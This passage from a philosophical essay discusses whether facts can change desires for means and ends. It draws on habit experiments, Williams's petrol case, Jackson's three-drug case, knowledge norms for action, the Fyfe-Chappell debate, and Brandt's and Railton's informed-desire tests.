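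Habits also matter to the dispute over whether a desire for a means can outlast the belief behind it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) repeat a story about a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. When he notices his mistake, he walks to another door. He wants to get into the building and knows which door is open, but for a few moments neither the desire nor the knowledge guides where he walks. Habit explains his route without the leftover desire to use the old door that a philosopher might attribute to him, like that of the man who still wants to visit CoffeeWorld.

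### Long training in people

If long training turns actions into habits in rats, it should do so in people too. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that it did, in a study of 31 people who pressed buttons for snacks. Those who had trained for three days were less affected than those who had trained for one when the experimenters let them eat a snack until they were sick of it. Several of the researchers who hoped to build on this result could not produce the effect. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts:

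| People | Task | Shorter training | Longer training | How the researchers made responding pointless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to prevent a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to prevent a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | Removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to earn pictures of coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | Announced that some coins now lost points |
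| 64 | Press a button for M&Ms or Fritos | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Let people eat one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press a button for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Let people eat one snack until they wanted no more |

People changed what they did in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, their responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74% on average, and their responses to the other signal by only 2%. But longer training did not reliably make people less flexible in any experiment. In the three experiments with rewards, the data favoured no effect of training length by roughly four to one. The shock and noise experiments were much less conclusive. There was a hint of an effect in the noise experiment, but the group with the most training showed no more sign of habit than the group with the least.

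De Wit and colleagues call all five procedures outcome devaluation, but not all of them change an end. The students in the shock experiment presumably disliked shocks as much after the electrodes were disconnected as before, but they no longer believed that pressing the pedal would spare them one. In the coin experiment, the two people with the most coins won cinema vouchers, so the coins were a means from the beginning, and people learned from the announcement that some coins were no longer useful as a means. Only the snack experiments reduced how much people wanted the thing they were working for. The shock, noise and coin experiments are therefore better evidence about facts and desires-as-means than about what happens when an end changes.

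The experiments with shocks also show how hard it is to identify a habit from behaviour. De Wit and colleagues asked the students afterwards how confident they had been that the disconnected wrist was safe, and the average answer was about 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. A student with even a slight doubt could sensibly press the pedal just in case, since pressing had almost no downside. Some of the responses that look like habits may therefore have been deliberate precautions.

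People in the snack experiments kept pressing quite often for food they no longer wanted. They may have done so from habit, or because they thought the experimenter expected it. In the last experiment, de Wit and colleagues added a faster task and told people to respond only for the snack they preferred. They then responded to the preferred snack's signal about 22 times out of 27, and to the other signal fewer than three times. Clear instructions removed most of the apparent habit, even after more than 11,000 presses.

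Failing to find habits in the laboratory does not show that people don't form them. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a habit (range 18 to 254), so three days in a laboratory may be far too few. They also cite a study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. In a laboratory, people may form a habit and then override it because they are paying attention. Tricomi's volunteers were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to override a habit, and they were told only on the first day that they could stop pressing.

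Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, tested this idea by giving half of their participants something to keep in mind while they responded. Those participants more often failed to hold back when a signal stood for a reward that had lost its value. These mistakes could mean that people had formed habits and needed some effort to suppress them. But a missing belief would explain the mistakes equally well if distracted people forget which rewards have lost their value.

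Other researchers doubt some of the earlier evidence for human habits. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that people who seemed to be responding out of habit in one widely used task knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have guided their responses. The same ambiguity affects research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients with the disorder are more likely to keep pressing a pedal after it has become useless, and psychologists at first took this as a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think it more likely that the patients have ordinary habits but are worse at acting on their goals, which would also explain why they keep pressing.

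### Whether a rat has beliefs

Some philosophers would deny that a rat has any beliefs to test. Donald Davidson argued in 1975 that a creature cannot have beliefs without the concept of belief, and that it cannot have this concept unless it can interpret language. If he was right, the rat that stops pressing the lever does not believe anything about it, however rational its behaviour looks.

Psychologists can also describe the rat's behaviour in terms of associations. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) discusses two ways links between ideas could take the place of beliefs and desires. The thought of food might call to mind the action that has produced it in the past. Or the animal might think of an action it could take, which calls to mind the result, and then respond to how attractive that result is. Either link would connect pressing with food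 without requiring anything as elaborate as a mental sentence that pressing causes food. *GOALIATH*, which offers its own theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that even the two criteria assume more theory than they need to.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) uses more cautious terms: "belief-like" states represent how probable things are, and "desire-like" states represent how valuable they are. That caution seems right for the lever experiments. Rats store something about what their actions lead to and something about how good the results are, and an experimenter can change one without retraining the other. This feature of beliefs and desires is the one that matters for explaining why an animal takes a means, whether or not rats have beliefs in Davidson's sense.

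Heyes and Dickinson rightly point out that people readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and can do so even for a sunflower turning towards the sun. We therefore learn little about an animal from such an explanation unless some results would count against it. The pigeon that keeps returning to a signal it would do better to leave alone is a useful example of an animal failing the test.

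### An end, a belief or an obstacle

With people, an experimenter can state a fact and see what they do. This is quicker than training a rat, but it gives the experimenter less control. A woman who is told that an evening course would raise her earnings may enrol because she now believes it would. But she may also enrol because she took the remark as a sign that someone thought well of her, or because the conversation made her think about money more than usual, which could strengthen her desire for it.

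If she does not enrol, there are even more possible explanations. She may not have believed what she heard, or may have known it already. She may not care much about earning more. Or she may want the money, believe that the course would bring it, and give up halfway through a long application form. If someone then helped her fill in the form, she might enrol without any change in her desires or her beliefs about the course. An experimenter who had only given her the fact would have wrongly concluded that facts about earnings do not motivate her.

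Researchers can separate some of these explanations by asking her, before and after, how much she expects the course to raise her earnings, as de Wit and colleagues asked their students about the electrodes. They can also choose at random who is offered information and who is offered practical help, which keeps the effects of the two separate.

What people do after giving up a means can also help show whether their causal belief or their end has changed. Suppose a man stops taking a painkiller after reading that it does not work. If he buys a different one, he evidently still wants relief and has changed only his view of how to get it. If he buys nothing, he may have stopped minding the pain, decided that no painkiller works, or been unable to buy one because the chemist was shut.

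## Acting on false, uncertain and missing beliefs about means

A false belief about means can motivate a person as strongly as a true one. Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in a bottle is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it.

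Williams concluded that the man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, but that if he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to what he believes. It sounds odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Williams acknowledged that the opposite answer has some appeal, because if the man drinks, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why, just as they would if the belief were true. He rejected that answer because he thought that a person's reasons are what they could find by deliberating, and deliberation can expose a false belief.

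According to Williams, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if they wrongly believe the act would help satisfy it. The man's case meets both conditions. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief. His desire for gin does not, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy it. The second condition involves only an end and a belief, so Williams's answer does not depend on whether a desire-as-means is anything more than its base. By the same reasoning, Fyfe's woman with the poisoned glass wanted to drink from it but had no reason to.

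### Objective and subjective reasons

Many philosophers distinguish objective reasons, which depend on how things are, from subjective reasons, which depend on how the person believes them to be. They would say that Williams's man has a subjective reason to drink but no objective one. Because the glass contains petrol, he also has a strong objective reason to put it down.

Dealy accepts both kinds of reason, and lists J. L. Mackie, Richard Joyce and Mark Schroeder as others who do. But Derek Parfit and Kurt Sylvan say that the man has only an "apparent" reason to drink, and Jonathan Dancy and Judith Jarvis Thomson deny that there are subjective reasons at all.

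Dealy thinks an action is rational if the subjective reasons for it are not outweighed by the subjective reasons for doing something else. This view might be useful because it distinguishes Williams's man from a man who wants gin, knows that the glass holds petrol and drinks it anyway. Neither has an objective reason to drink, but only the second is irrational.

A theory of apparent reasons can distinguish the two men just as well, since only one of them seems to himself to have a reason. Dealy reports that Parfit and Schroeder use roughly the same test, which is whether the person would have an objective reason if their belief were true. Their disagreement about the petrol is therefore largely about whether an apparent reason is a kind of reason or only something that seems to be one.

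People who reject subjective reasons altogether can agree with Williams that the man acts rationally, but they must also explain his rationality without mentioning his reasons. They could, for example, appeal to coherence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in both this drinker and the madman with the nuclear button.

In *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, Sepielli gives an example from American football. In 2000 the San Francisco 49ers drafted the quarterback Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game. They could have drafted Tom Brady, who became one of the best quarterbacks in history. When people are asked whether the 49ers should have drafted Brady, some say yes, some say no, because nobody could have known how good he would be, and some say yes in one sense and no in another.

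A person making a decision may be unable to separate these senses, though they are easy to separate years later. Sepielli points out that someone who is sure of a fact asks what to do given that fact, rather than what to do given that they believe it. The man with the bottle thinks "this is gin" rather than "I believe this is gin", so he can't notice that his subjective and objective reasons conflict unless he begins to doubt what he is drinking.

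### Facts that nobody has mentioned

A person can also have a reason without knowing it. Suppose a woman is walking to the station to catch a train to her sister's, and the train has just been cancelled. The cancellation is a reason for her to take the bus, but it will not motivate her to do so, because she has not heard about it. If she sees a friend at the bus stop and gets on the bus to talk to him, she does what the cancellation gave her reason to do, but not because of it.

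In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish "a reason" from "your reason". If someone is unkind, that is a reason not to go out with them, even if you don't know it. But it can't be your reason for turning them down until you find out.

Williams accepted that unknown facts can be reasons, but thought they had to be fairly closely relevant to what the person was doing. Otherwise we say only that the person would have a reason if they knew. He did not try to draw an exact line, but suspected it depended on whether the person's ignorance helps explain what they do. The woman's ignorance helps explain why she is still walking to the station.

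### Three drugs

The man with the petrol has a false belief and the woman walking to the station lacks a true one, but someone can also face a hard choice while knowing exactly what they don't know. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described such a case, similar to one that Donald Regan had published in 1980. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

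Suppose partial relief is worth 50, a complete cure 100, death −1,000 and doing nothing 0. For simplicity, suppose also that drug A is certain to bring partial relief.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 1,000) = −450 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | (0.5 × −1,000) + (0.5 × 100) = −450 |

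Jill should give drug A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. Whichever of B and C is the cure would do John 50 units more good. If she tried to choose the drug most likely to be best, she would rule out A and toss a coin between B and C. Giving B would make sense only if she were more than about 95.5% sure that it was the cure.

Jackson was asking what Jill morally ought to do, but the case also shows how a desire for an end can attach to a means. Jill wants John to be well, but the means she should want most is one she knows won't cure him completely. She is not mistaken about anything. Her beliefs that B might cure John and that it might kill him are both well founded, but the second should influence her far more than the first.

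Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, objects that real people cannot calculate expected utilities. A real Jill could choose from at least 24,000 prescription drugs in the United States, in any dose or combination, and each choice could turn out in thousands of ways. She could not list the outcomes, let alone put a number on each. He is right about the full calculation, but Jill can choose a drug without it. With the values above for relief and a cure, and even chances, drug A has the highest expected utility as long as death is worth less than doing nothing, so she does not need to decide whether death is worth −1,000 or −50,000.

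Philosophers who disagree about Jill mostly disagree about what "ought" and "right" mean, or should mean. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defines objectivists as those who hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences. On this view, if B is in fact the cure, giving B is right and giving A is wrong. Feldman accepted this result for a similar case in 1986. Prospectivists, including Mason and Jackson, hold that the right act is the best one given what the person can know, so Jill is right to give A.

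Objectivists have to explain why Jill, a conscientious doctor, would do something she knows to be wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* suggests on their behalf that conscientious people normally avoid acts they know to be wrong, but Jill has no way to identify the right act, so she may settle for a small wrong for fear of doing a much worse one. This answer is coherent, but it is strange to say that a doctor acted wrongly when she made the only sensible choice.

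Mason has some sympathy with the reply that both sides are right in different senses. If Jill later learns that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she might say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. John might say that she was right to give A, because he wants doctors who don't gamble with their patients' lives. Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, thinks that merely distinguishing two senses avoids a real moral question. In his view, a doctor who takes an unjustified risk with someone's life acts wrongly even if no harm results. He adds that the problem is familiar outside philosophy. Financial advisers often ought to recommend shares that they know will not bring the highest return, because they can't tell the shares that will from others that will do terribly.

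Sepielli's account best explains how the choice looks to Jill herself. It defines what a person subjectively ought to do as their best attempt at doing what they have objective reason to do. Jill knows that her objective reasons favour another drug over A and that her subjective reasons favour A, but she doesn't need a further rule to decide between them. Giving A is her best attempt at helping John's health, and she has already taken into account that another drug would be better in reaching that conclusion.

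Jackson also uses the case against the view in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people ought to do what they would want to do if they were fully rational. Smith counts people as fully rational only if they have all the relevant true beliefs. A fully informed Jill would know which drug was the cure and would want to give it. So A, the drug that the actual Jill ought to give, is the one drug she can be certain her fully informed self would not choose. Asking what a better-informed person would want is therefore risky unless one can also find out what that person would know.

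A test to identify the cure would be worth 50 to Jill, but she doesn't have one, so she has to reason from what she already believes.

### Reasoning from what one knows

Jill's belief that either B or C would kill John came from careful reading. If she had guessed or misread a label, the belief might have motivated her just as strongly. Philosophers disagree about what standard a belief about means must meet before someone may act on it.

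Hawthorne and Stanley consider choices in which one option would be best if some claim were true and another if it were false. In such a choice, they say, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if, and only if, you know it.

They argue partly from how people criticise one another. Hannah and Sarah have a table booked at a restaurant, and Hannah leads the way on a hunch instead of asking for directions. When they end up on the wrong street, Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. Similarly, a doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe seems negligent, even if it turns out to be clean.

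Hawthorne and Stanley's best example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for her ticket. She reasons that she will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing and that a cent is better than nothing, so she ought to sell. The reasoning is absurd, although its first step is almost certainly true. They argue that it fails because she does not know she will lose.

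Jill can follow the rule without knowing which drug is the cure. She knows that there is an even chance of B being fatal, and Hawthorne and Stanley allow her to reason from that. By "chance" they mean how likely something is given everything the person knows. They give the example of a driver at a fork who doesn't know which way the restaurant is but knows that three of the five people he asked said left. He may turn left for that reason, but it would be a mistake for him to reason as if he knew that the restaurant was on the left, even if he made the same turn.

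Schwarz objected to an early version of the rule in 2007. He describes Mary, who does not know that Fred is to the left, and Alexandre, who does not know whether Veronique will ever turn up. He thinks both act rationally, and he wouldn't blame them even if both turned out to be wrong. On his view, people can only consider their evidence and choose something they think has a good chance of success without excessive downsides. This view also explains why selling the lottery ticket for a cent is a mistake. A one in 10,000 chance of $5,000 is worth 50 cents on average, but the seller treats this very small chance as no chance at all.

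Hawthorne and Stanley could answer that Mary knows Fred is probably to the left, and both sides would then agree about what she should do. The two sides still disagree about people who are less confident than they should be. For example, a man knows he turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious about it after leaving home. If he should act on how confident he feels, he should perhaps go back and check. Hawthorne and Stanley think he should not treat his anxiety as a reason to go back, though they would excuse him if he did.

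### Luck and well-supported mistakes

Other philosophers require less than knowledge. Littlejohn (2009), in *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action*, observed that epistemologists were "lining up" to replace the knowledge rule with one based on justification. A belief is justified, roughly, if the person holds it on good enough grounds. His own rule, proposed the same year in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, requires the belief to be both justified and true.

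Three cases help to separate the rules. In the first, Audrey pays her friend Coop the ten dollars she owes him in a place where many banknotes are fake, though neither of them knows this. Her notes are genuine, so she has paid her debt, but on the usual view of such cases she does not know that she has, because she could easily have been wrong. In the second, Hannah takes Sarah to a restaurant where Hannah has eaten for years, not knowing that it burned down three days ago and now operates two blocks away. In the third, Hannah guesses the way to a restaurant and happens to be right.

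| May a person reason from a belief that is... | Audrey: justified, true by luck | Hannah's memory: justified but false | Hannah's guess: unjustified but true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No | No | No |
| Justified and true | Yes | No | No |
| Justified | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any belief at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Audrey is the hardest case for the knowledge rule. Hawthorne and Stanley say that people have a good excuse for acting on something they don't know if they have every reason to think they know it. That seems right for a doctor whose carefully checked needle turns out to be contaminated, but it is hard to see what Audrey needs an excuse for. She paid the ten dollars she owed, and Littlejohn remarks that Coop would not care whether she did so knowingly.

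Littlejohn makes a similar point with a prison guard who has orders to shoot anyone who tries to escape. George is trying to escape, and the guard has good grounds to think so. But some actors are walking around dressed as prisoners, so the guard does not know that George isn't one of them. His orders require him to shoot, but the knowledge rule forbids him to act on the one belief that would justify shooting. Littlejohn thinks this is a contradiction, though it may not quite be one, since Hawthorne and Stanley separate what a person ought to do from what they may reason from. Even so, the rule seems too strict, because it leaves the guard no proper way to reach the right decision.

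Hannah's mistake about the burned restaurant is a harder case for Littlejohn's own rule. Her memory is usually excellent, and she had no reason to ask anyone the way. In the same position with the same information, she ought to reason the same way again. Littlejohn still thinks her belief was not a proper basis for her decision, because it was false. He explains that people can go wrong either by bringing about something they ought to avoid or by not taking enough care to avoid it.

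But these faults seem to involve different kinds of reason. Hannah had no objective reason to go to the old address, because the restaurant was no longer there, but she had a good subjective reason, and she reasoned well. A single rule that requires both truth and justification makes it harder to say both things about her. Similarly, Dealy notes that people who require true belief or knowledge have to deny that the man with the petrol gets even a subjective reason to drink from his belief.

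A rule that lets people reason from any belief has the opposite fault. It would count Hannah's guess as good reasoning, along with a doctor's decision to use a dirty needle because he felt optimistic about it. The most plausible rule for judging how well someone reasoned is therefore the one that requires justified beliefs, including justified beliefs about chances.

One of Hawthorne and Stanley's own examples may seem to count against this. A woman's husband, Mordechai, goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries, and then he comes home. Hawthorne and Stanley think he could fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing. Perhaps he could, but few people would make the same complaint if she had given away his fishing rods, so the complaint may reflect how much a spouse owes a missing partner rather than a rule about all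 practical reasoning.

High stakes also cause trouble for the idea that knowledge is always enough to act on. Hawthorne and Stanley assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows. Suppose Jill knows, from a reliable handbook, that B is the cure. On their view, B is then worth 100 and checking the handbook again would be worth nothing to her, even if it took no time, but most patients would want her to check.

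Hawthorne and Stanley suggest two ways to deal with problems of this kind. The first is that people stop knowing something when too much depends on it. A student could then read the handbook and know which drug was the cure, while Jill read the same page and did not. The second is that Jill acts properly if she gives B without checking, but reveals a dangerous habit, because a doctor who never checks will do the same when she only seems to know. The second view is easier to believe, and it also explains why hospitals have checking procedures that apply even to doctors who are right.

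### Faulting the end, the belief or the connection

Imagine three fathers who each fail to give a sick daughter an antibiotic at bedtime. Alan does not care whether his daughter recovers. Ben wants his daughter to recover but believes the antibiotic is useless. Carl wants his daughter to recover and knows the antibiotic would help, but he watches television all evening and never thinks of it.

Alan's fault lies in what he wants as an end. Williams would call him cruel or selfish, but not irrational, since giving the medicine would serve nothing that Alan wants. Philosophers who think that reason itself requires certain ends would disagree. Either way, telling Alan more about antibiotics is unlikely to motivate him to give the medicine.

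Whether Ben deserves criticism depends on how he came to his belief. If the pharmacist told him by mistake that the bottle held only sugar syrup, he had a false belief but reasoned well from it. If he never read the label because he was in a hurry, he was careless. And if he would have read the label on his own medicine, the fault in his belief may come partly from a fault in his ends, because people take more trouble to be right about things they care about.

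Carl has the right end and the right belief but has failed to connect them. He was not at fault for not thinking of the medicine at noon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a new student who intends to earn a doctorate need not already intend to submit the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to do so when the time comes. Carl's attitudes become incoherent only when bedtime arrives and he still does not intend to give the medicine.

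People can also do the right thing and still deserve criticism for how they decided. Dealy holds that a person's deliberation is open to criticism if they fail to take proper account of their subjective reasons, whatever they go on to do. If Jill, John's doctor, gives him drug A because she likes the colour of the box, she has chosen the right drug but ignored the danger of the others. John has no complaint about the treatment, but the way she chose it gives him good reason to find another doctor.

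## Whether facts can change desires-as-ends

Alan, the father who does not care whether his sick daughter recovers, may know exactly what an antibiotic does. More information about antibiotics would be unlikely to move him, because he lacks the end that would make it useful. Philosophers who take the Humean view go further and hold that no fact of any kind could lead Alan to care about her by reasoning alone. Their argument has five steps:

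1. A factual belief represents how things are.
2. A desire-as-end does not represent how things are. It is an aim to make or keep them a certain way.
3. So no set of factual beliefs entails a desire-as-end. A person could hold all the beliefs and lack the desire without contradicting themselves.
4. Reasoning from facts can lead a person only to what those facts entail.
5. So reasoning from facts alone cannot give anyone a new desire-as-end.

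Hume defended the second step by calling desires "original existences", meaning they are not copies of anything and so cannot be true or false. As Hubin (1991) explains in *Irrational Desires*, Hume thought a desire can be contrary to reason only because of a belief that goes with it. For example, someone who wants to wear a garlic necklace can be irrational only if they irrationally believe in vampires. The necklace is a means to staying alive, and the mistake is in the belief about vampires, not in the wish to stay alive.

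Hubin accepts most of Hume's conclusion but not this argument for it, which assumes that only something true or false can be contrary to reason. A gambler may care only about winning and know that the events he is betting on are independent, yet bet as if they were connected. He believes nothing false, but he acts irrationally. Humeans therefore need another argument that ends, unlike actions, can't be criticized as irrational in this way.

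Step 4 is also doubtful, because evidence can support a belief without entailing it. Wet streets do not entail that it has rained, for example, but people can reasonably conclude from them that it has. Perhaps facts can support an end in the same way. A Humean has to reply that facts alone give no support to any end, which is much more controversial than step 3.

### Entailing, causing and justifying

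Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Facts do not entail ends.
- Facts do not cause people's ends to change.
- Facts do not justify ends.

Most philosophers accept the claim about entailment, at least for facts that aren't about what is good or what anyone has reason to do. The claim about causes is false. Allport's students took a subject because it was required and came to care about it for its own sake, and they could hardly have done so without learning something about it.

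The serious disagreement is about justification. *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* describes a view on which the value of a thing gives people reasons to want it. On this view, the reason to go out for ice cream is that eating it would be pleasant, not that one wants it. Someone who doesn't want any might still enjoy it, just as someone whose friends have to drag them to the gym might enjoy the exercise. Similarly, the suffering of Alan's daughter gives him a reason to care about her, whatever he wants now. Humeans can call Alan cruel, but they deny that he has overlooked a reason.

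### Fyfe on praise, blame and character

Fyfe holds in his Atheist Ethicist post that no belief entails a desire-as-end and that beliefs are irrelevant to changing such desires, which people must change through praise, condemnation, reward and punishment. He also thinks that moral character consists only of ends, so warning the mother about the poisoned formula does not change her character. Similarly, teaching a child that all squares are rectangles does not make the child more virtuous, though teaching the child to love mathematics might.

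Fyfe's remark about entailment does not support his remark about irrelevance. Praise usually works partly by giving someone a belief, for example that other people approve of sharing. A child may share at first to get more praise and later come to like sharing for itself. Fyfe could answer that repetition produced the new end and that the child never inferred it from anything. That is plausible, but it rules out only inference, and the belief still helped to bring about the new end.

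A reader called Thayne thought he had a counterexample. A friend of his despised gay people for religious reasons, and supported a Colorado measure that, as Thayne described it, let employers and landlords discriminate against them. After long discussions in which Thayne used argument rather than praise or blame, the friend gave up his religion and came to believe that gay people should be free from discrimination.

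Fyfe suggested that the friend's end had never changed. The friend had always wanted to promote what is good and prevent what is bad, and he had relied on scripture to tell them apart. On this view, his hostility was like the collector's desire for the supposed Van Gogh, because he opposed homosexuality as an instance of something bad. By removing the belief about scripture, Thayne had stopped a good person from doing harm but had not made him a better person.

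This explanation may be right, but it is incomplete. Losing his faith in scripture would explain why the friend stopped opposing gay rights, but not why he began to support them, since he could have become indifferent. Perhaps he had always wanted people to be treated fairly and had made an exception on religious grounds. Or perhaps he came to care about gay people during those discussions, in which case he acquired a new end. We would need to know how he had felt about unfairness to other groups, and whether any contempt remained after his faith had gone.

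A desire to promote "what is good" is also so general that it could explain almost any change of values. Suppose a man became convinced that cruelty was good and began acting cruelly. By the same reasoning, his end would be unchanged and he would be as good a person as before, which few people would accept. It is more natural to say that someone's character includes their particular concerns, such as a dislike of seeing others hurt, and that these can change along with their beliefs about what is good.

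### Judging an end by its effects

Fyfe thinks facts are important in deciding which ends to have. Anything a person wants as an end also has effects, so they can judge it as a means to other things they want. In his Atheist Ethicist post on second-order desires, he compares his desire for a healthy body with his conflicting desire for chocolate. Being healthy helps him get other things he wants and eating chocolate does not, so he has more reason to give up the desire for chocolate.

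Knowing this does not make the desire go away. One of Fyfe's readers reported that when he realised he could not have both of two things he wanted, his desire for one of them faded or disappeared. Fyfe replied that gamblers, smokers and drinkers often wish a troublesome desire would disappear, and it does not. He suspected the reader really had one desire that he could satisfy in two ways. Someone who wants company for the evening may stop wanting to see one friend after arranging to see another, but still wants company as an end.

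Facts about the effects of an end also matter to other people. If Alan's neighbours want children to be safe, they have reason to praise parents who care and condemn those who do not. In *On Debating the Rationality of Ends* (2016), Fyfe says that moral reasoning is ordinary means-end reasoning about which desires to encourage. He denies any further rational standards for ends, and compares himself to an atheist studying theology among people who argue about what God is like.

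On this account, facts can justify encouraging or discouraging an end only to someone who already wants something else. If caring about his daughter would not serve any of Alan's other ends, the neighbours have a reason to change him that he does not share.

### Chappell's objection

Chappell asked Fyfe about a person who believes that they would want something if they were more rational. Fyfe replied that such a belief might be false, as a belief in God might be. Chappell answered that its truth did not matter. He compared three statements:

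- "P is true, but I don't believe it."
- "I would believe P if I were ideally rational, but I don't believe it."
- "I would desire P if I were ideally rational, but I don't desire it."

Chappell thinks anyone who sincerely makes one of these statements is incoherent. If so, a person who believes they would want something if ideally rational is committed to wanting it, even if the belief is mistaken.

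Another reader offered a counterexample: "I want a cigarette but I think I am mistaken to do so." Chappell replied that a reluctant smoker craves cigarettes but does not value them. To tell the two apart, he suggested that most people would be as happy to lose a craving as to satisfy it, but someone who values philosophy would not be happy to have the interest wiped from their mind.

Fyfe thought that what Chappell called values were ordinary desires, not a separate kind, and that people have reason to keep them because they help to fulfil other desires. He doubted that anything could be worth wanting in any other sense. He asked how people could have evolved an ability to detect such worth, and who would be right when they disagreed about it.

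Chappell pointed out that his objection required only that people believe some things are worth wanting, not that anything is. He thought Fyfe's comparison with beliefs about what pleases God failed, because someone can coherently believe in God and not care about pleasing him. But he argued that anyone who understands what a reason for action is must have some desire to do what they believe they have most reason to do. Fyfe's last reply was that people call things intrinsically valuable only when they already want them.

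Fyfe's last reply does not fit everyone. A person may read about the treatment of farm animals, conclude that they ought to care about it, and be troubled that they don't. Chappell explains this discomfort better than Fyfe does. But the person could also become coherent by giving up the belief that they ought to care, just as the politician who finds that he needs a murder to stay in power can give up his ambition. And a belief about what an ideally rational person would want is not an ordinary factual belief. For such a belief to affect Alan, someone would first have to convince him that an ideally rational father would care about his daughter, and Humeans would deny that facts about her illness show this.

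Michael Smith is close to Chappell here, as he ties what people ought to do to what they would want if fully rational. But he is also a Humean about motivation. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) quotes a 1994 passage in which he wrote that Humeans need not deny that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. A Humean can therefore agree that the person who reads about farm animals is being incoherent, while holding that only a desire would move them to act.

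Fyfe and Chappell also used the word "desire" for different purposes. In *Theorizing about desire* (2008), a post on his blog, Chappell suggests that a theory of desire might focus on feelings if it is meant to match ordinary talk, on drives if it is meant to predict behaviour, and on evaluations if it is meant to explain what is good for a person. Fyfe mainly wanted to explain and change behaviour, so he had good reason to count the smoker's craving as a desire.

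### Desires that would survive the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a way to test ends against facts in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He considered what would happen to a person's desires if they repeatedly pictured the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as irrational if it would not survive. In Hubin's illustration, wanting children would be irrational for anyone who would stop wanting them after thinking often enough about dirty nappies and sleepless nights.

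Hubin objects that we should ask whether a desire should survive learning the facts, not whether it would. Suppose a friend wants to invest in Megamotors solely to make money, but its shares are about to crash. Learning this would rightly remove her desire to invest, because investing would not make her money. But a man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he thought vividly about where it comes from. Hubin sees no reason for the man to change his plans just because such thoughts would put him off. Likewise, someone might want to spend their life with a person, but stop wanting to if they knew every thought that person had ever had. If they will never know those thoughts, it is hard to see why this counts against staying together.

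Learning the facts could also create a desire. A woman who learned that she would enjoy skydiving might start to want to do it. But Hubin thinks she already had a reason to skydive, because she wanted pleasure and skydiving would provide it. Her new desire comes from that end and her new belief about how to achieve it. If learning facts instead had some odd effect on a man's brain that made him want something unrelated to his existing ends, this would give him no reason to pursue it before he wanted it.

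Brandt gave two reasons to care about his test. Most people prefer desires that would survive it, and desires that would fail it often harm the people who have them. He admitted that these reasons would not persuade someone who did not care about happiness or avoiding inner conflict. Hubin observes that the test therefore matters to people because of what they already want.

Peter Railton's proposal avoids some of these difficulties. He imagined a fully informed, clear-thinking version of a person, and asked what that adviser would want the actual person to want. The adviser need not share the person's tastes. An adviser who knew every thought a partner had ever had might no longer want to live with that partner, but could still advise the actual person, who will never know those thoughts, to stay. Likewise, an adviser who had lost the taste for tripe after learning the facts could still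 tell the man to enjoy his dinner.

This makes Railton's test better than Brandt's for giving advice, but its result still depends on how the facts affect the adviser. If knowing everything made the adviser bored with life or contemptuous of the actual person, that person would have little reason to listen. We could require the adviser to keep the person's present ends, but then the adviser could correct only beliefs about means and instances.

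Similar proposals appear in desire theories of welfare. The simplest version, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, counts whatever people actually want. Other versions count only what a person would want if they knew more. Murphy (1999) contrasts these with a simple theory that never excludes an actual desire on the ground that the person would lack it in some imagined situation. The simple theory can avoid implying that drinking petrol is good for Williams's man if it counts only ends. He wants what is in the bottle only because he believes it is gin, so the theory can leave that desire out without asking what he would want if he knew more.

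### A correction or only an effect

A fact corrects a desire if it shows that the desire involved a mistake. The friend's desire for Megamotors shares involved a mistake, but the man's appetite for tripe may not have. He may have known all along where tripe comes from and simply avoided thinking about it. If so, a vivid description that puts him off changes his desire without correcting a mistake.

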